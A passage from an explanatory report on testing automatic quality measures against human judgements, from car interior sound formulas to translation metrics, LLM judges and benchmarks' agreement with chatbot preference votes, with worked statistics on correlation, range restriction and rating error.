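A formula that has passed this test can still fail when cars change. Engine noise used to cover many other sounds. Suppose an engine produces 55 dB in one of the ear's critical bands and a pump whines in the same band at 45 dB. The engine masks the whine. Without the engine, the tyres and wind might produce only 40 dB in that band, making the whine clearly audible. Passengers may then complain about the whine even though the overall sound level has fallen.

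Electric cars have many such sources. *Target setting and practical Improvement for sound quality of electric vehicles* lists the drive unit, the compressor, pumps and the motors that adjust the seats. Some of these sounds are steady, while others are brief or keep changing, so sound level alone is a poor guide and no single psychoacoustic measure covers them all. Road noise also becomes more noticeable. Hybrid cars can be affected too. According to *Objective Quantification of Harmonic Impulsive Sounds and Interval Prediction of Sound Quality*, their engines are quieter overall, which makes the engines' impulsive sounds much easier to hear.

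This undermines formulas based on older cars. If a panel rates twenty petrol cars whose engines mask every pump, the pumps don't affect the ratings, and the regression gives tonality little or no weight. The formula will still produce a number for an electric car, but it won't reflect the whine. In *Objective and Perceptual Sound Quality Analysis*, Baqersad, Dao and colleagues therefore consider the existing research on the interior sound of combustion cars less relevant now.

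Thiede (2023) points out in *Methodology for Sound Quality Metric Development* that people's expectations depend on the machine, so these may change as well. A hum that seemed normal in a petrol car might suggest a fault in an electric one. Measuring the hum would not reveal this, because only the listener's expectations have changed.

The formulas in the 2024 study were meant particularly for electric cars, and switching off the engines removed the masking by engine noise. But a coasting car doesn't reproduce the sound of a motor under load, so the jurors judged road noise without much of the other sound an electric car makes when it accelerates.

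An engineer who wants to keep using an older formula therefore has to have a panel rate electric cars with their motors and pumps running, and compare the ratings with the formula's predictions. If the errors are no larger than they were for petrol cars, the engineer can keep the formula. If cars that whine consistently get worse ratings than predicted, the formula needs a term for the whine, just as the impact measure needed one for looseness.

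## How is an automatic score for AI outputs tested against human ratings?

Researchers test an automatic score for AI outputs in much the same way as engineers test a harshness formula. They collect outputs from several systems, ask people to rate them, compute the score for the same outputs, and measure how well the two sets of numbers agree. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, write the standard procedure as

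r = ρ(s, h)

where s is the list of automatic scores, h is the list of human ratings for the same outputs, and ρ is a correlation. In this field an automatic score is usually called a metric. Researchers still have to choose which measure of agreement to use, and whether to compare single outputs or the averages of whole systems. The same metric can look excellent with one choice and poor with another.

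### Measures of agreement

Take seven invented language models, each with an automatic score out of 100 and a panel's average rating out of ten:

| Model | Score | Panel rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.0 |
| B | 50 | 4.0 |
| C | 60 | 5.0 |
| D | 70 | 6.0 |
| E | 80 | 7.1 |
| F | 81 | 7.0 |
| G | 82 | 6.9 |

The coefficient r from the earlier sections is the Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the gaps between systems. Here it is 0.997 because the seven points lie almost exactly on a straight line. One very bad system can raise it a lot.

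The Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank and then calculates Pearson's r on the ranks, so the relation between scores and ratings doesn't have to be linear. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Counting from the bottom, model E is fifth by score and seventh by rating, and model G is seventh by score and fifth by rating. Each adds 4 to the sum, so the correlation is 1 − 48/336, or 0.857.

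Kendall's correlation is based on how many pairs of models the metric and the panel put in the same order. They agree on 18 of the 21 pairs and disagree on 3, which gives (18 − 3)/21, or 0.714. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, 18/21 or 0.857. Without ties, each can be calculated from the other, but pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to someone who has to choose between two models.

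| Measure | Question it answers | All seven | Only E, F and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Do ratings rise in proportion to scores? | 0.997 | −1 |
| Spearman | Are the two rankings similar? | 0.857 | −1 |
| Kendall | How far do correctly ordered pairs outnumber the others? | 0.714 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often does the metric pick the better of two? | 0.857 | 0 |

Pairwise accuracy treats a mistake about two nearly equal models as seriously as a mistake about two very different ones. Soft pairwise accuracy takes the panel's uncertainty into account. For each pair, the researcher calculates a p-value from the human ratings, which is the probability that model A would lead by at least this much if the two were equally good. It is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is, and about 0.5 if nothing separates them. The researcher does the same with the metric's scores and averages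 this credit over all pairs:

credit = 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

If the panel's p-value is 0.49 and the metric's is 0.51, ordinary pairwise accuracy counts a mistake, while the soft version gives a credit of 0.98. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.45, both favour A, but the soft version gives only 0.57 because the panel's result is much more certain than the metric's. *TASER* (2025), a paper on an LLM-based translation metric, explains that the soft version rewards a metric for matching the level of certainty in human ratings.

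Researchers can also compare metrics by how much human rating work they save, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does.

### Systems that are close in quality

The metric in the invented example ranks models E, F and G exactly backwards, although its correlation over all seven is nearly perfect. Correlation falls when the things compared are close in quality, a problem statisticians call range restriction. It matters because someone choosing a model is unlikely to consider A or B. It also matters when benchmarks are compared with human-preference ratings of chat models, because people are mostly interested in the leading models.

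Vehicle engineers studying brake judder warned that a measurement might predict ratings less well when the ratings cover a narrower range. Brake judder is a vibration that drivers feel when braking gently at high speed, usually because the brake discs vary in thickness. The engineers made discs with different amounts of unevenness so that the same car would produce anything from good to very poor ratings. They filtered the vibration with ISO's human-sensitivity filters, took its r.m.s. value over short windows and compared the result with drivers' ratings from 1 to 10. R² was around 70 percent for vibration of the steering wheel and body, and around 60 percent for the brake pedal. The engineers attribute this good result partly to the wide range of ratings. Drivers' ratings had a resolution of only about half a point, so among cars that all deserve a 7 or a 7.5, much of the variation would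 come from rounding.

A standard formula shows how much worse it could get. If the new set of cars has u times the spread of the old one, and the errors stay the same size, then

new R² = u²R² / (1 − R² + u²R²)

Halving the spread lowers an R² of 70 percent to 37 percent, and cutting the spread to a third lowers it to 21 percent. The measure is as accurate as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

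Eigler and colleagues found something similar in translation. To test metrics without paying for human ratings, they had a language model damage good texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and checked whether each metric's score fell as the damage grew. They then compared the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking from human ratings. The two rankings correlated at 0.77 to 0.96 for answers to Czech and Slovak questions, but only at 0.28 to 0.49 for English–Czech translation. Eigler and colleagues attributed the weak result to the translation systems, which were all so good that they were difficult to rank. A metric that detects severe fabrication may not help in choosing between two good translations.

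### Single answers and whole systems

The Czech and Slovak questions came from a dataset by Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*. Native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine that many local people could answer but few outsiders could. Language models answered them, and two annotators judged whether each answer was correct. Libovický and colleagues then compared several metrics with these judgements, first between models (system level) and then on single answers (item level). These are the correlations for text questions:

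| Metric | How it works | Between models | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | Shared runs of characters | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| BLEURT | Model trained on human ratings | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| M-Prometheus | LLM judge | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Libovický and colleagues write that the string-overlap metrics' correlations with human ratings exceed 0.85 between models. By Spearman's measure, only chrF exceeds that figure, while BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, reaches 0.73. That is still high for such a simple method, probably because so many of the answers are names, and matching text is enough to check whether a name is present. On questions about pictures, chrF's correlation between models dropped to 0.55, while the Llama judge stayed accurate.

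Every metric does worse on single answers than on a whole set, where its mistakes can cancel out. Of every hundred text answers, people found about 33 correct and the Llama judge about 34. The judge misjudged nine answers, wrongly passing five and wrongly failing four, so its total was almost right. It also tended to misjudge answers to the same questions whichever model had written them, and such errors do little to change the models' ranking.

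A metric that correlates highly with human ratings across models is therefore good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding which of that model's answers to show to a customer. The system-level correlations are also less certain than they look, because they rest on about five models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

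If a metric favours one model's style, averaging over more answers only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *BALSAM*, a benchmark of Arabic tasks. They first ranked 22 models with ROUGE, and with BLEU for translation. SILMA-9B, a small model, ranked first, well ahead of much larger ones.

When the researchers read samples of the answers, they found that SILMA's were short, like the reference answers. If the reference was "Paris", SILMA answered with that one word, while other models wrote 25 words or more and scored lower on the overlap metrics. Arabic also attaches "the" to the noun, so "book" and "the book" count as different words. BLEU can also give a correct answer a score of zero when the reference is one word, because it combines matches of one, two, three and four consecutive words, and a one-word reference contains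 no run of four.

Al-Matham and colleagues had three people rate every model's answers to 254 questions from 0 to 3. They correlated each metric with the human ratings within each of thirteen kinds of task, then averaged the results. The average correlation was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU and 0.18 for BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. In creative writing, the correlation for ROUGE was −0.51, so people tended to prefer the answers it scored lower. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average correlation of 0.92. The researchers dropped the overlap metrics, and SILMA fell to the lower third of the table.

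Their published averages also show range restriction. The table below gives the Pearson correlation with the average human rating, first across the 21 models that completed every task apart from translation, then without the two that people rated lowest, DBRX and Mistral Large.

| Metric | All 21 models | Without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| LLM judge | 0.88 | 0.88 |

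The values are approximate because the metrics' averages cover the whole test, whereas the human ratings cover only a sample. But nearly all of ROUGE's apparent success comes from separating two very poor models from the rest, while the LLM judge also distinguishes between the better ones.

Al-Matham and colleagues point out that the LLM judge agreed with the average of the three people better than the people agreed with one another, 0.92 against 0.75. This comparison favors the judge, since an average of three people is steadier than any one of them. If the people's errors are independent, a fourth person of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.82. The judge's figure is still higher, provided the 0.92 and the 0.75 cover the same answers. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the same family as the judge, came seventh in the human ratings and second in the judge's. The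 judge may be biased toward its own family, or the gap may just reflect a difference between the sample and the full test. A GPT-4o judge agreed with people nearly as well.

### The WMT25 translation test

The most thorough tests of this kind take place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Its organisers published a quick ranking based on automatic metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), but they call human evaluation more reliable and use it for the official ranking. They then use the same human ratings to test the metrics.

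*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. In most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). In the other two, a formula set the score by taking off 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. The organisers picked source texts that were hard to translate and longer than in earlier years.

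For whole systems they used soft pairwise accuracy. It gave nearly the same scores as the ordinary version, but separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. For single segments, which were mostly paragraphs, they counted how often a metric put two translations of the same text in the order that people did. A tie counted as correct if people had tied too, and the software chose for each metric how small a difference should count as a tie. These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs that had a professional reference translation:

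| Metric | How it works | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
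| Sentinel-src | Source text only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking whole systems. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three on single segments, ahead of metrics that had beaten them in recent years. COMET-22 did poorly at ranking whole systems, partly because developers had tuned some of the translation systems to metrics like it.

Sentinel-src is a control that scores a translation without using the translation itself, so its results show how well a metric can do with no relevant information. They also help explain why the LLM judges did poorly on segments. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when people tied, which suggests that people tied on about 19 percent of pairs. Random guessing with no ties would be right about 40 percent of the time. Claude 4 was right 35 percent of the time, but it was among the best at ranking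 systems, so it is unlikely to be worse than random guessing. More likely, it often gave two translations the same round number, such as 85, and the test counted each of those ties as a mistake if people preferred one translation. Lavie and colleagues consider the result surprising and call for more analysis. They suggest that the difficult texts, longer segments and wider variety of languages may all have contributed.

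The overlap metrics also depend on a good reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the professional translation used as the reference ranked above every machine translation with pairs where it ranked only in the middle. With the weaker references, system-level agreement with human ratings was about 0.15 lower for BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1, but higher for several LLM judges, which don't use the reference.

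Some of the disagreement on single segments may come from the human ratings. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, two for each source text. The linguists agreed with each other on which of the two was better 75.3 percent of the time. The conferences' annotations agreed with the linguists 42.7 percent of the time and contained 12.3 percent of the errors the linguists had marked. The 42.7 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. If it comes from counting marked errors rather than from the slider, an annotator who marks few errors will produce many ties. Even so, finding subtle errors would do little to improve a metric's measured agreement with ratings like these.

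Popov and colleagues also show that LLM judges have become better at judging single translations. Their best evaluator, which combines the outputs of three language models, agreed with the linguists 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for a well-known earlier method running on GPT-5.4 and 65 to 68 percent for people with good English but no training in translation.

The 2026 edition continued the task, with a focus on judging translations in context (WMT, 2026). It also adopted a new measure for testing metrics on single segments, pairwise difference Pearson, which covered eight priority language directions, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models. Researchers calculate the differences in human rating and in metric score between each pair of translations of the same text, then correlate the two sets of differences. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*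 (2025) examined this kind of measure on earlier WMT data.

If people rate one pair of translations 90 and 88 and another pair 90 and 30, the 2025 measure penalizes a judge equally for ranking either pair backwards. The new measure penalizes the second mistake far more. It also needs no rule for ties, so it should penalize a judge less for giving round numbers to translations of nearly equal quality.

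### Do LLM judges use the same scale as people?

A metric can rank outputs correctly and still disagree with people about how far apart they are. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, examined this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats a pupil's ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from answers to exam questions. Choi and colleagues treat the quality of an output as the hidden quantity, θ, and estimate it from a judge's ratings. The probability that an output gets a rating of at least k is

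P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which an output has a 50 percent chance of getting k or more, and α sets how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of that point. If α is 2 and β₄ is 0.5, an output of quality 1 has a 73 percent chance of getting at least a 4, and an output of quality 0 has a 27 percent chance.

Choi and colleagues first tested whether the ratings of seven LLM judges kept the same meaning after trivial changes to the instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. No judge passed on every criterion. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, more detailed instructions made most of the ratings more consistent.

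They then compared the width of each judge's rating scale with that of people's. For each judge, they took the typical quality of the outputs it gave its highest rating and subtracted the typical quality of those it gave its lowest. They divided this gap by the same gap for people, so a ratio of 1 means the two scales are equally wide. Most ratios were between 1 and 2.5 for summaries, conversations and chatbot answers, but they went as high as 4.4 for the visual quality of generated and edited images.

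The ratio may partly reflect how often a judge uses the ends of its scale, and a judge could get a high ratio just by avoiding extreme ratings. The method assumes that quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for every judge. If people give the top rating to 40 percent of outputs and the bottom rating to another 40 percent, the typical qualities of these two groups are about 0.84 standard deviations above and below average. If an LLM judge gives each of those ratings to only 5 percent, they are 1.96 standard deviations above and below average, and the ratio is 2.3.

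How the estimates change as the human rating rises is more informative. When people rated a summary higher for coherence, the quality estimated from each LLM judge's ratings also rose, though the rate differed between judges. This seems to be a difference of scale, like that between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which a conversion could correct. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as the human rating rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges' ratings reflected something other than what people were rating, a problem that a conversion can't fix.

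The correlations on single outputs fit this reading. They are 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, whereas LLM judges reached 0.7 to 0.8 in *CUS-QA*. Those judges only had to check whether an answer matched a stored one, and people agree much more about that than about how natural a conversation sounds. Choi and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

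### Error in rating units

The ITU's Recommendation P.1401 is telecommunications engineers' standard procedure for testing programs that predict how good a phone call or video will seem. People rate clips from 1 to 5, and the engineer calculates each clip's average rating and a confidence interval, the range that probably contains the average a much larger panel would give. The engineer then fits a rising curve that converts the program's output into ratings. This removes differences of scale like those between LLM judges and people.

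P.1401 uses the Pearson correlation, the root-mean-square error and the outlier ratio. The root-mean-square error gives the typical size of the program's errors in rating points. The outlier ratio is the share of clips whose predicted rating falls outside the confidence interval.

These figures would have been a useful warning in the example of the seven invented models. The best-fitting straight line is rating = 0.097 × score − 0.85, with a typical error of 0.13 points. The panel's ratings for models E, F and G differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the metric isn't precise enough to rank them, even though its correlation is 0.997. If the panel's averages are accurate only to within 0.3 points, there are no outliers, and the panel can't rank these three models either. If they are accurate to within 0.1 points, models E and G are outliers, and the metric really does rank the three models in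 the wrong order.

Fitting a new curve for every test also hides constant errors, such as the two-point error in the harshness example. Anyone who relies on the predicted ratings themselves therefore has to set the curve in advance and test it on new ratings.

*CUS-QA* and *BALSAM* measure agreement mainly with correlations, and the main WMT25 tables use ranking measures. Lavie and colleagues also did something close to measuring error in rating units. For each metric, they calculated how far one translation system must lead another for there to be an 80 percent chance that people's ratings of the two differ significantly. They compared this with the lead that has an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant on the metric itself.

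| Metric | Lead significant on the metric | Lead significant in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| TASER-Ref | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A 2-point BLEU lead is almost certainly not due to chance, but people may not rate the leading system's translations any higher. The thresholds in the last column depend on the number of ratings, since a bigger panel can detect smaller differences. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds in place of human evaluation.

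Lavie and colleagues also tested how well each metric could pick out one kind of outlier, the worst failures. These were translations into the wrong language, dialect or script, which people scored below 10 out of 100. The test used a measure called F1, which is high only if a metric finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86 percent and the best metric 74 percent. For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator reached 98 percent and the best metrics 84 percent. Even Sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translations, reached 76 percent.

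## Do benchmark scores predict which language models people prefer?

In the translation tests, people rate the same texts that the metrics score. Benchmarks for chat models usually score answers to one set of questions, while users ask other questions and judge the whole answer. These benchmarks can differ widely in how well they predict people's preferences. In an October 2026 experiment, one had a correlation of 0.95 with those preferences and another had a correlation of −0.30.

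### Ten assistants from one base model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, asked ten AI agents to each turn the same NVIDIA base model into the best assistant they could, a stage developers call post-training. The base model could continue a text but hadn't learned to answer requests or to stop writing. The agents were leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours over six days, chose its own training data and wrote its own code. Their instructions said the results would be evaluated by people and on unseen tests, but named no benchmark.

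All ten assistants share a base model, so differences in size or early training can't explain why people prefer one to another. NVIDIA's own post-trained version of the base model, NVIDIA Instruct, served as a reference.

Huang and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and 4 for safety. To put the scores on one scale, they calculated how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA Instruct:

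progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (Instruct score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6, the Astra model (trained by GPT-6 Astra) 46.0 and NVIDIA Instruct 66.0. The Astra model's progress was therefore 61 percent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. A model's overall progress is its median over the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points. The median excludes the other four because calculating progress means dividing by that lead, which was small or negative on those benchmarks.

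The human votes came from a website that worked like Chatbot Arena, except that visitors could also pick a question from a bank. Voting ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco, so many of the voters were probably AI researchers rather than typical users.

Huang and colleagues kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes after dropping those cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, and all votes from browsers where this happened most of the time. They also mixed in pairs where one answer was off-topic, and voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102. They then excluded 496 votes on battles in which the models could search the web, because answers with citations look different from ordinary chat. This left 795 votes for the Bradley–Terry ratings.

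With style control, the Astra model (1,095) and NVIDIA Instruct (1,094) were nearly tied for first, and the DeepSeek model (887) was last. The 95 percent interval for most models was about 50 points either way, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain.

### Which benchmarks agreed with the voters

The table gives Spearman correlations across the ten models. Huang and colleagues report most of the figures for the ordinary ratings. The MultiChallenge row and the style-controlled figures for individual benchmarks are approximate values calculated from their published scores and ratings.

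| Measure | What it scores | Ordinary rating | Style-controlled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | LLM judge rates answers to real requests from 1 to 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge compares answers with a baseline model's | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SciCode | Tests run on scientific programs | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Median answer length | Length of the model's answers to voters | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Overall progress | Median over 12 benchmarks | 0.73 | 0.72 |
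| AIME 2026 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| MultiChallenge | LLM judge passes or fails replies in long conversations | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 33 competition mathematics problems | −0.30 | −0.22 |

WildBench and Arena-Hard probably did best because they resemble the vote most closely. In both, a language model judges whole answers to open-ended requests, without requiring a particular answer format. WildBench's requests, like most of the questions in the arena's bank, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

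Using an LLM judge isn't enough to make a benchmark predict preference well. MultiChallenge also uses one, but its judge checks each reply against a specific requirement instead of rating overall quality. All ten models scored between 13 and 17 percent, which left little difference to detect. SciCode predicted preference well with ordinary software tests.

The two mathematics contests predicted people's preferences poorly, partly because they were too hard for these models. On HMMT, nine of the ten models solved at most four of the 33 problems, so a single lucky answer could move a model up several places. The exception was the Muse model, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had been trained on long worked solutions. It scored 66.7 percent on AIME, about three times NVIDIA Instruct's 21.7, but came eighth of ten in the style-controlled human ratings. In 8.6 percent of its answers to voters,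 its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed and the website had to prompt it for a final answer.

Answer formats caused other mismatches. The GPQA scorer looks for a last line of the form "Answer: X". The Step model omitted this line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The GLM model had the second-highest ordinary rating of the ten, but it scored 2.6 percent on a test of finding passages in long documents because 400 of its 485 answers lacked a required prefix. These failures would matter to a developer whose software reads the answers automatically, but someone reading a chat answer wouldn't notice them.

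### How much ten models can show

If a benchmark were unrelated to people's preferences, a sample of ten models would still produce a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty. With 20 benchmarks, one such result is likely by chance. The correlation of 0.73 for overall progress exceeds that threshold, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. The interval for AIME runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the experiment doesn't prove that AIME is a worse predictor than overall progress.

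One model can change a result completely. If the Muse model is left out, the correlation for AIME rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

WildBench's result is better supported. Its interval starts at about 0.8, and in a second round of voting, with retrained models, it also correlated well with the style-controlled ratings, at 0.79.

### Ranking models and tracking improvement

After the first vote, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the records of its own model's battles (between 213 and 276 per model), including the answers and votes. The agents had three more days to improve their models. People then compared the new versions in a second arena, where 1,096 votes counted towards the ratings. NVIDIA Instruct was the only model in both arenas, so the researchers measured improvement by how much each model narrowed its gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the style-controlled ratings.

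Eight of the ten models closed some of the gap, and the median gain was 28 points. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 percentage points, and the two sets of changes had little correlation (−0.19). These six models show how the changes diverged. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Agent that trained the model | Change in benchmark progress | Change in human rating, relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Median answer length |
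|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 | +172 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +1 | +98 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −18 | +68 | 342 → 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11 | +6 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | −13 | 394 → 468 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +4 | −14 | 335 → 322 |

Even for WildBench, changes in score correlated only weakly with changes in the human ratings (about 0.26, calculated from the published scores). The DeepSeek model gained the most on both measures, but the MiniMax model's WildBench score fell slightly while its human rating rose.

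An invented example shows how a score can rank models perfectly and still be useless for this purpose:

| Model | Score before | Rating before | Score after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 900 | 40 | 960 |
| B | 50 | 1,000 | 51 | 1,030 |
| C | 60 | 1,100 | 62 | 1,100 |

The correlation between scores and ratings is 1 both before and after retraining. But the scores changed by 0, 1 and 2 points while the ratings changed by 60, 30 and 0, so the correlation between the changes is −1. Model A improved the most for users, but its developer would have seen no progress in its benchmark score.

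This can happen because differences between models and changes within one model have different causes. A generally well-trained model tends to do better on science questions and also to write better answers, so the two go together across models. A developer who revises one model may change only one of them. The MiniMax model's progress fell largely because it stopped writing the "Answer:" line. That line was missing from 80 of its GPQA answers in the first round and 1,435 in the second, and its score dropped from 48.3 to 4.7 percent. The model is very unlikely to have lost that much scientific knowledge. A-weighted level can mislead engineers in a similar way when a change to a car replaces a hum with a hiss.

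Changes are also harder to measure than differences between models, because they are smaller and contain the errors of two measurements. If a model's rating is uncertain by about 50 points in the first arena and 40 in the second, its change is uncertain by about √(50² + 40²), or 64 points. Only three of the ten models changed by more than that. Error in NVIDIA Instruct's rating shifts all ten changes equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation. A correlation of −0.19 across ten models is therefore consistent with a moderate positive relation that there were too few votes to detect. But it rules out benchmark progress as a reliable guide to whether these models had improved for users.

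### Basque: training that the benchmarks missed

An earlier experiment collected far more votes and made more controlled changes to its models. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to use Basque, changing one training ingredient at a time. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared 21 chatbots and cast 12,890 votes. They judged content and language quality separately, and gave an overall verdict when the two conflicted. Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for taking part, and had to find and ban some people who voted carelessly to win them.

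For the smaller Llama model, these were the effects of adding a large collection of Basque text, and then example requests with answers in English and Basque:

| Training | Average Basque benchmark accuracy | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 assistant | 51.8% | 722 |
| With Basque text | 62.7% | 942 |
| With Basque text and example requests | 64.2% | 1,050 |

Both steps had a large effect on people's preferences. The first raised benchmark scores by 11 points, but the second raised them by only 1.5. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, which test a model's knowledge of Basque and of the world better than they test its ability to carry out a request. A developer relying on them would have concluded that the example requests were hardly worth including.

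The chatbots' average scores on the same benchmarks predicted people's ratings well, with Spearman correlations above 0.80 for content, language and overall quality. Average scores on English benchmarks correlated positively but not significantly with the ratings, and those on Spanish benchmarks did not correlate with them. Some individual English and Spanish benchmarks correlated negatively, because training that improved a model's Basque often made it worse in other languages.

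Local content also mattered. The best predictors included exams and trivia questions written in Basque, rather than translations of English benchmarks. One English-language test about Basque culture did about as well. But 19 of the 21 chatbots were versions of Llama 3.1, and some had been trained on almost no Basque. Much of the correlation probably reflects the difference between models that had learned the language and those that hadn't. Of the two strongest chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every benchmark both took, but people preferred GPT-4o.

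### Estonian and spoken conversation

Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, tested 26 chat models on seven Estonian tasks. People compared only 12 of the models, judging their answers to 57 open questions, most of them translated from MT-Bench. Their preferences had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with scores on national school exams, 0.80 with scores on finding the word that fits a definition, and only 0.48 with scores on correcting grammar.

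News summarisation, scored with the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L, had the lowest correlation, 0.44. Eleven of the 12 models scored between 0.112 and 0.135, while Mistral Nemo scored 0.034. Without Mistral Nemo, the correlation calculated from the printed scores is only about 0.1. Gemma 2 9B, which people liked least, had a higher ROUGE-L score than DeepSeek V3, which they ranked second.

The exams' correlation with people's preferences also depends heavily on including weak models. It falls to about 0.5 without the three smallest models, an example of range restriction. An LLM judge predicted people's preferences better than any of the tasks did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared answers to the same open questions that people had judged, and its results correlated with theirs at 0.94. It was also one of the 12 models being compared, but it ranked itself third while people ranked it first, so it doesn't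 seem to have favoured its own answers.

Speech adds qualities that a written answer doesn't have. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, benchmarked 18 audio models on 40 tasks and then had people talk to seven of them. Each of 776 participants had one ten-minute conversation with a randomly chosen model and rated it from 1 to 6. Scores on the full benchmark of about 16,000 items had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction, or about 0.72 without the lowest-rated model.

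Among dissatisfied participants, 42.8 percent complained that the model sounded robotic and 17.2 percent that it was wordy. Only 8.7 percent complained that it had misheard them. Still, participants' satisfaction correlated more strongly with how well the model got the task done (0.78) than with how natural it sounded (0.63). Gan and colleagues think the benchmark may fall short because it concentrates on correctness.

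### Frontier models

The models in these experiments were mostly small or are now old, and the evidence about newer ones is less reassuring. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested five leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra) with dialogue games, in which models have to cooperate or exchange information through conversation. It compared the resulting ranking with that of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation was 0.60, which means the two rankings put eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order. A random ranking of the five models would match LMArena's at least that well about 12 percent of the time.

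Much of the disagreement came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena. If voters ranked it last of the five, it alone accounts for both wrongly ordered pairs. The correlation counts this as a fall of two places, although dozens of other models lie in between. This one mistake would badly mislead a company choosing a chat assistant, even though the overall agreement looks moderate.

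LLM judges may also do worse on a wider range of models than they did in Huang and colleagues' first arena. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had a judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed anchor model and ranked the models by the results. Averaged over various anchors, the rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's, which means they matched the voters' order on about 74 percent of pairs. WildBench matched it on 41 of 45 pairs, or 91 percent.

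The judge may have applied different criteria from the voters, or been given different kinds of request. These seem more likely to be the main problem than the use of an anchor to save many comparisons, because the anchor rankings correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the judge's comparisons of every pair of models.

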